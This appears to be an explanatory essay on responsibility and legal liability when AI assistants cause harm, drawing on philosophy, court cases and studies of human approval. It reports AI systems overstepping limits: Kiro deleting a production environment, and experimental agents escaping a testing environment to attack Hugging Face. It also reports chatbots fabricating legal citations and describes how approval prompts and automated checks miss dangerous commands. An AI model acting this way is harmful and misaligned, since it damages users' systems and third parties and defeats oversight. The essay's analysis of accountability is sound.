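| Time | The rest of the day | Ten minutes before the disk is full |
| Competence | She has run this database for years | She is covering for a colleague |
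| Authority to refuse | Nobody will object | Her manager has told staff to stop holding the assistant up |

It is fair to blame her in the first version but mostly unfair in the second, although the vague prompt was a reason to ask which files the assistant meant. If she could have had an answer within a minute, she is somewhat at fault for not asking. People can meet each condition to varying degrees, so blame should vary too.

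Responsibility can also depend on earlier choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a drunk driver who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because he chose to drink, knowing he would drive afterward. Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility *tracing*. If the engineer had turned off detailed prompts because they annoyed her, some of the blame traces back to that choice. If the company set the twelve-hour shift and a designer wrote the vague prompt, some of the blame traces back to them.

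Working at night does not by itself excuse her, because a good assistant can supply much of what a tired person lacks. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning for the team that runs Kiro, AWS's coding assistant. Less than 14 minutes later, an AI agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step, with each claim linked to the query behind it. The agent could read the team's cloud accounts but not change them, and the engineer on call decided what to do. This is the team's account of its own product, but a diagnosis with linked evidence gives the engineer a much better basis for a decision than a bare "Proceed?" prompt.

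### Blame and the duty to answer

"Responsible" has at least two meanings, and Matthias mentions both. It can mean that a person should explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others can rightly resent, censure or praise them.

The engineer has a duty to answer in both versions of the story. After the night shift, she should report what she approved, say what she thought "routine clean-up" meant, and help recover the orders if she can. None of this means that she did wrong. Her explanation may show that she didn't, if it reveals that the prompt never named the files.

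People who never clicked anything also have a duty to answer. The engineer's manager should explain the instruction to stop holding up the assistant, and the developer should explain why the prompt contained no list. A company that stops inquiring once it finds an approval won't get these explanations. It may not get the engineer's either, since people who expect punishment have a reason to say as little as possible.

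### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that for some machines, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Normally, the operator accepts responsibility by using a machine as its manual specifies, because the manual tells them what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

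This breaks down when a machine changes its behaviour by learning as it operates. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that uses camera images to learn which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer's algorithm was suitable and correctly written, but the vehicle was relying on experience it had gained on Mars. Neither person had enough control to deserve blame, and Matthias calls this the *responsibility gap*. He thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

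Many assistants use a model that doesn't change between updates, so they may not learn in quite this way. But the software around the model can have a similar effect. Somarouthu's team stores engineers' corrections and feeds them into every later session, so the agent's behaviour depends partly on earlier incidents. Even without such a memory, an engineer usually can't predict which files a language model will select.

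An approval gate seems to close the responsibility gap because a person accepts responsibility for each action. Matthias considers a similar arrangement for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but calls it a "trivial solution". The machine is meant for places with no expert to check its results, and he says nobody would need it if an expert were always available. That argument doesn't apply to operational assistants, which people use alongside experts to save the experts' time.

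His more troubling point is that people can't really supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has better information than they do. Somarouthu says that an engineer could in principle do the agent's investigation, but not across dozens of accounts on a weekend night during an incident. The engineer can follow the links and check some of the evidence, but can't easily find out what the agent failed to look for. If the missing evidence would have changed the decision, the signature shows who approved the action, but the engineer didn't have the control that would justify blame.

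Unpredictability is not always an excuse, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on a result they knew would be random. Similarly, an engineer who knows that an assistant sometimes picks the wrong files is responsible for relying on it without checking. This answers much of Matthias's argument if she chose the assistant and knew roughly how often it was wrong. The reply is weaker if her employer chose it, or if the developer told her that it was more reliable than it is. She also may not know the assistant's error rate as she would know the odds of a coin toss, if all she has to go on is that its last 500 suggestions seemed fine.

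In some cases, nobody may be to blame. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance, so the people harmed can get compensation without anyone finding a culprit.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish worries that people will find a culprit anyway. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

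One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. At four in the morning, two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed.

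The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made things worse. But "human error" rarely refers to the errors of people like the plant's managers, who had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running, or the designers, who had built a control room that gave the operators misleading information.

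The engineer at four in the morning is in a similar position, except that her prompt gave her too little information, while the operators' instruments misled them. Her company's log also records her approval under her name. Anyone can find that entry in a minute, but finding out why the prompt was vague might take weeks. Good records could therefore make early, unfair blame more likely, unless they also include exactly what she saw on her screen.

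Operators do not always get the blame. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software caused at least six massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish writes mainly about how the public and the media assign blame, which doesn't establish how much an operator deserves. But her argument gives a reason to distrust the first account of an accident, particularly one from a company with a product to protect.

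### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that responsibility gaps can occur, but think that designers and institutions can prevent them. Their account develops the idea of *meaningful human control* from the debate on autonomous weapons. Having a person in the loop is not enough for such control if, for example, that person presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

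The first, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. One of their examples is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An assistant that picks out unnecessary backups by their age could fail in the same way. The engineer's reason for deleting a file is that the company no longer needs it. Age is often a good guide to that, so the assistant might be right for months before it deletes an old file that the company still needs.

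The second condition is also called tracing, but here it applies to everyone who designs or uses the system. At least one of them must understand what the system can do and its possible effects, and the same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the developers know that the assistant confuses old files with unnecessary ones, but assume that users will check. The engineer knows she will have to answer for the deletion, but thinks the assistant is more reliable than it is. Each has only half of the required understanding, so there is still a gap.

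Users therefore have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft before takeoff. But a pilot relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if they did their work badly, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers must not make the user's check impossible or unreasonably hard. On this view, the engineer should find out before her first night shift whether the assistant names the files it wants to delete, and the developer should make that easy to find out.

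This seems a better answer than blaming whoever clicked or giving up on blame, but it leaves open how much understanding is enough and whose reasons the system should track. Nobody could meet the tracing condition for a language model if it required predicting every output, but a well-trained engineer could if it required only knowing what the assistant can access and what kinds of mistakes it makes. As for whose reasons count, an assistant that deletes backups to save money might track a manager's reasons perfectly but not those of the engineer who has to approve the deletions.

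The tracing condition also depends on how people see their role, since a rule that makes someone responsible does not guarantee that they will feel responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which the more people trusted the automated system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over if something went wrong. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating the car, but their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over.

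This is only indirect evidence about assistants, because a driver who must suddenly take the wheel is in a different position from an engineer with a request on her screen. A direct test would compare how responsible people feel when they make the same decisions with and without AI advice. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that people who accept responsibility will be ready to act on it.

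### The Kiro outage

A dispute over an AWS outage shows why the meaning of "user error" matters. In December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which they use to track their AWS spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out both accounts. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the 13-hour interruption began after engineers let Kiro make changes and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS reportedly gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior employee described at least two "small but entirely foreseeable" outages and said that engineers had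 let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervening.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and no customers had asked about it. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. According to The Decoder, the company also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that AI's involvement was a coincidence, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

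The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. An engineer may have had too many permissions, and Kiro may have used them to delete an environment that the engineer would have left alone. Amazon is right that tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an AI tool attempted it. But Kiro's choice still matters, because a permission to delete something does no harm until it is used.

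"User error" is also ambiguous, because the user could be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up the permissions. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known about them, and so may have failed the knowledge condition through no fault of their own. The public accounts do not establish whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment or what the engineer saw. We can't infer this from Kiro's default setting, because users can choose which actions need approval. An engineer who read "delete and recreate the environment" and approved it would deserve much more blame than one who approved a vague request to fix a fault.

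The engineer may not have chosen the tool freely either. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and closely tracked adoption. Gizmodo reports that the company steered employees towards Kiro over rival tools that engineers would have preferred. This weakens the argument that the user chose the assistant, though a weekly-use target doesn't require anyone to let the assistant change a live system unsupervised.

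After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was only user error. Companies also add safeguards after ordinary human mistakes, so the new rule doesn't prove that Amazon was at fault. But it does show that Amazon could have required a second reviewer earlier, which the engineer presumably could not have done.

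Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, is harsher in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accusing Amazon of cutting staff, pressing the rest to use AI, and then blaming them for not supervising it properly. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports recent cuts of about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. The January cuts came after the outage, and neither figure shows that the team involved was short of people. But Quinn makes a good point about peer review, which works only if enough reviewers have time to do it.

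A separate series of failures on Amazon's shopping site led to a similar argument in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of the failures involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer's share of the blame would depend partly on whether the tool showed where the advice came from and how old the page was. Roytburg reports that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. A senior executive had also written that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

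Amazon still called this a user error unrelated to AI, but added that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have. This is a fuller answer than the one Amazon gave about Kiro, because here the company admitted that its own systems contributed.

In August 2026, AWS released Kiro Crew, which runs several Kiro agents at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) says Kiro Crew lets work such as investigating incidents and migrating systems continue "without active supervision". If nobody approves the individual steps, any user error must be in how someone set up the job or in the decision to leave it unsupervised.

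## How do courts, professions and contracts divide liability?

If the loss of the backup orders-0304 costs customers money, a court can't order the assistant to pay. Software is not a legal person, so it can't own anything and nobody can sue it. Courts attribute its actions to a person or a company, then decide whether that party is liable, meaning it must compensate someone or accept a penalty. Liability often falls on someone other than the person most to blame, and several parties can share it.

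### Whose act is it?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers contracts that computers make. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can form a contract even if nobody knew what it was doing. If a company's assistant orders a larger disk without anyone knowing, the company is probably still bound by the order.

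The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats programs, including "electronic agents", as instruments of the people who use them rather than as agents in the ordinary legal sense. The difference matters when a person or program exceeds its instructions. If a company tells a purchasing clerk to spend no more than $50 and the clerk signs an order for $5,000, the company can refuse to pay unless its own conduct led the supplier to believe that the clerk had authority. If it does refuse, the supplier may have a claim against the clerk. If an AI assistant places the same order, the supplier has no clerk to pursue, and the company will find it harder to escape the contract because the order came from its own tool.

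In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting, which attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. An optional article protects that person from an action they could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that they did not expect it. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

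In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold ether for about 250 times its market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had broken its contract. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program only did what its code required. This approach is less useful for a language model, whose developers can't predict specific actions, such as which files it will pick.

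A software supplier can be its customers' legal agent, although the software itself can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under discrimination law because they had delegated part of their hiring to it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

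The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerned a partial refund of a few hundred Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow claims after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

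Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

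The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an employee, since companies normally answer for what their staff tell customers. Its point about the link was better, because a careful customer could have followed the link. But Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or know which part was right. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

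Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on the liability of people who use pre-programmed tools. Hedley's message to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also made the case easy by offering no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used or how it had checked the answers, and by relying on a contract term without supplying the text. Because the ruling rests on negligence, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence, though it still could not have blamed the chatbot.

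### California's AB 316

California has written a similar rule into statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule covers everyone from the company that trained the model to the business that used it.

The California law removes the defence that the AI acted by itself, but it doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case. A defendant can still present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A developer could argue, for example, that a customer was partly at fault for switching off the approval gate.

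### Professionals who sign

Many professionals have a personal duty to check their work, whatever tool produced it. Most of the test cases have involved lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research in a passenger's injury claim, and the resulting filing cited six decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

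The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance is not in itself improper. But a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. LoDuca trusted a colleague of many years, which would be a sensible excuse in most offices, but his signature made the citations his responsibility too. Anyone can look up a citation, so it is much easier to prove that a lawyer didn't check one than that an engineer didn't think hard about forty file names.

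The penalties have not stopped the problem. By November 2025, a public database kept by legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving invented material, many of them involving people without lawyers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. It said lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. The court also refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

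Medical regulators take much the same position. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It also said they should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. These rules govern a doctor's licence. In a malpractice claim, the court decides whether the doctor gave reasonable care, and the doctor's agreement with the software does not settle that question.

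This is harder to defend when a hospital requires its doctors to use a system. The American Medical Association, a professional body and not a regulator, argues that whoever imposes such a requirement should bear the liability if it prevents doctors from reducing the risk.

Oregon has extended a version of the professional's duty to ordinary office work. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (June 2026) says that human review is complete when a responsible person confirms that an AI output is factually correct, suitable for its use and "something they are willing to stand behind". Before releasing the output, the reviewer should honestly be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that."

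The test is useful because it gives people a reason to refuse. An employee who isn't comfortable saying this hasn't finished the review. But for low-risk internal work, Oregon asks only that the reviewer scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong. In repetitive jobs, such as converting scanned documents to text, checking a sample may be enough. A reviewer who samples 50 documents out of 1,000 must take responsibility for 950 that nobody has read. That could be reasonable if the sample shows very few errors, but the reviewer is then judging the process rather than each document.

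"It's on me" also overstates the employee's legal liability. Oregon's tort claims law generally requires public bodies to defend and indemnify employees who are sued over their work, except for serious misconduct. The state therefore usually pays the person harmed, though the reviewer still answers to a manager.

### The employee's share

The same division applies in private companies. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If customers sue over orders-0304, they will sue the company, because it has a contract with them and money to pay damages.

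The company might then want to recover its loss from the engineer. California's labour code largely prevents this for ordinary carelessness, because it requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Under the sliding scale used by German courts, an employee pays nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence, although a court may reduce the amount if it is out of proportion to her pay. Neither rule fully protects the engineer from losing her job. An engineer who approved a vague prompt at the end of a long shift would probably owe little or nothing, while one who deleted a file after a clear warning that it was the only copy might owe a good deal.

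### What vendors' terms can shift

Developers of AI assistants usually try to limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, require users to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before relying on them or sharing them. The terms also cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240.

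Businesses can negotiate better terms, but their contracts also commonly limit liability based on fees. Suppose the company pays $2,000 a month for the assistant, and the lost orders cost it $200,000. If liability is limited to 12 months of fees, the company could recover at most $24,000, even if the assistant was clearly at fault. It would have to bear the other $176,000 or insure against it.

Some vendors promise to cover certain claims against their customers. Communications of the ACM's *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* notes that these promises most often concern copyright. Microsoft makes such a promise for Copilot if customers use it correctly and don't deliberately misuse it. A copyright promise doesn't cover a company's losses when its assistant deletes the wrong file. The article also warns that vendors may change their terms without notice, and that employees benefit from their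 company's agreements only if they follow its procedures.

A contract binds only the parties to it, so a vendor's limit on liability does not bind a patient injured by an assistant's mistake. In the article, Matt Henshon, who chairs an American Bar Association committee on AI, says he expects someone harmed by a flawed product made with AI to sue the user, the user's company and the AI company together.

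Consumer law also overrides some contract terms. In Britain, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and any digital content it sells to consumers must be of satisfactory quality. EU law lets courts disregard unfair terms that a consumer did not negotiate. Businesses that buy from other businesses get much less protection, on the assumption that they can protect their own interests.

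### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, and the manufacturer must then disprove it. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

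US law is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but American courts have long disagreed about when software counts as a product.

The directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. If an assistant deletes someone's family photographs, that person may have a claim under the directive, but a company that loses orders-0304 has to rely on its contract.

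How a human's approval affects the claim depends on who gave it. If the owner of the photographs carelessly approved the deletion, a court can reduce the compensation. If a nurse carelessly approves a defective system's recommendation and a patient is injured, the nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

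The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Each country's law still determines whether a deployer or a user was careless.

### Can a user's permission open someone else's website?

A user can give an assistant permission to act for them, but the owner of a website may object. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. It also objected that Comet's assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent; doing so would have let Amazon block it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers accused Perplexity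 of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites, and Amazon sued days later.

The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems on 9 March 2026. Chesney relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, in which a company kept sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. On this view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even when it had the customer's.

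The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls this a question of first impression, meaning no earlier decision had settled it. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that the statute concerns access by a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool that helps the user enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers guide the assistant but never communicate with Amazon's directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

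Amazon's reply is somewhat persuasive. The user asks for a pair of shoes, but Perplexity's servers work out each click, so it is odd to say that Perplexity is not involved in the visit. Smith left this argument open by not deciding whether a company with more control over its assistant might be entering the site itself. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

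The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it does not establish a new legal regime for AI agents or decide whether Perplexity could be liable for other legal wrongs, and that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since done this. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, showing shoppers who used it a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

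That wording points to a risk for users, who may be breaking a site's terms themselves if they are the ones entering it. An engineer who sends an assistant to a supplier's website that bans agents is probably not hacking, at least in the western states, but her company could lose its account or face a claim for breach of contract.

### What must a developer foresee?

California's suit against OpenAI concerns agents that no customer was supervising. In July 2026, experimental agents escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and that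 OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards from models during testing and missed earlier signs of escape. AB 316 leaves open what OpenAI could foresee, so the state's evidence on this will matter even if OpenAI can't argue that the agents acted by themselves.

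OpenAI had warned for years about AI-powered cyberattacks, and the complaint reasonably uses those warnings against it, since OpenAI can hardly call a danger it described unimaginable. The courts may still have to decide how specific the foresight must be, because OpenAI could have expected some agents to try to escape without expecting them to attack this particular company. In negligence cases, it is usually enough to foresee the general kind of harm.

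California's legal theories are less direct than negligence. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's conduct a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. The state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and take away any profits from the risky ones. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Florida's earlier suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, does include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

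OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak legal defence, because a risk the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. OpenAI also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. This raises a real difficulty, because companies may publish less about their failures if their reports become evidence against them. But the state also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

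### Who usually answers for what

The employer and the deployer are often the same company, but they can differ, as when a nurse employed by an agency uses a hospital's assistant. OpenAI was both developer and deployer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it had no user's approval to cite.

| Party | Typically answers for | Common limits |
|---|---|---|
| User | Careless approvals; professional duties to verify; the terms of websites and accounts they use | The employer usually pays outsiders, and labour law may stop it from recovering the money |
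| Employer | Employees' negligence at work; poor training, staffing or instructions | Usually not acts unrelated to the job |
| Deployer | What the assistant tells customers; contracts it makes; its permissions and supervision | May have a defence if it took reasonable care; can recover only what the vendor's contract allows |
| Developer | Defective products; misleading claims about safety; harm from its own testing | Contracts cap most claims by business customers, but the EU's product rules override such caps for injured individuals |

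## Do human reviewers catch an assistant's mistakes?

Holding users responsible for what they approve assumes that they can usually tell a bad proposal from a good one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this assumption with the company's programming assistant. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they were prompted for permission before commands ran. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

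Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, an automated check that examines each tool call and blocks those it classes as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. It would have allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
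|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison points out that the check still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. Adding a human reviewer would catch few of these. If either the check or the reviewer could refuse a command, together they would stop 943 dangerous commands, raising detection from 89.0 percent with the check alone to 89.6 percent.

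The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. If they had caught 13.6 percent of them, the total would have been about 16. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people too, though 6 is a small number to draw conclusions from. At this rate, human review adds one catch for every 175 or so dangerous commands. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 1.75 million prompts for each extra catch.

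Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This looks like *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click all along. Fatigue also can't be the main explanation for the poor result, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

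Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results to explain why it was changing a default setting. Its article gives no rate of false alarms, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The testers were not working on their own code or on real projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer working on her company's server. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but probably not enough to make up for having less to lose.

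The experiment also planted only one kind of error, a command whose text was clearly dangerous, which an automated check is well suited to finding. The command that deleted orders-0304, the only copy of a day's orders, would have looked just like the commands that deleted the other old backups. An engineer might know that the file had no other copy, information the check lacked, but the experiment didn't test how often people catch mistakes of that kind. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

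Some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve commands themselves.

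### What people approve

In ordinary use, people reject only 3 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. A rejection rate alone doesn't measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, so these figures don't show that people review plans well and commands badly. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are mistakes, and an engineer rejects 30. Her rejection rate is 3 percent whether she catches every mistake or rejects requests at random and catches about one.

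Users may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people don't accept everything out of habit. A plan shows them what the assistant intends to do while it is still easy to change. A permission prompt interrupts work that has already begun, and often shows a command whose effects are hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that file run.

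The same paper analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, no one was reviewing the agent's actions because the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. A few reports fall into both groups.

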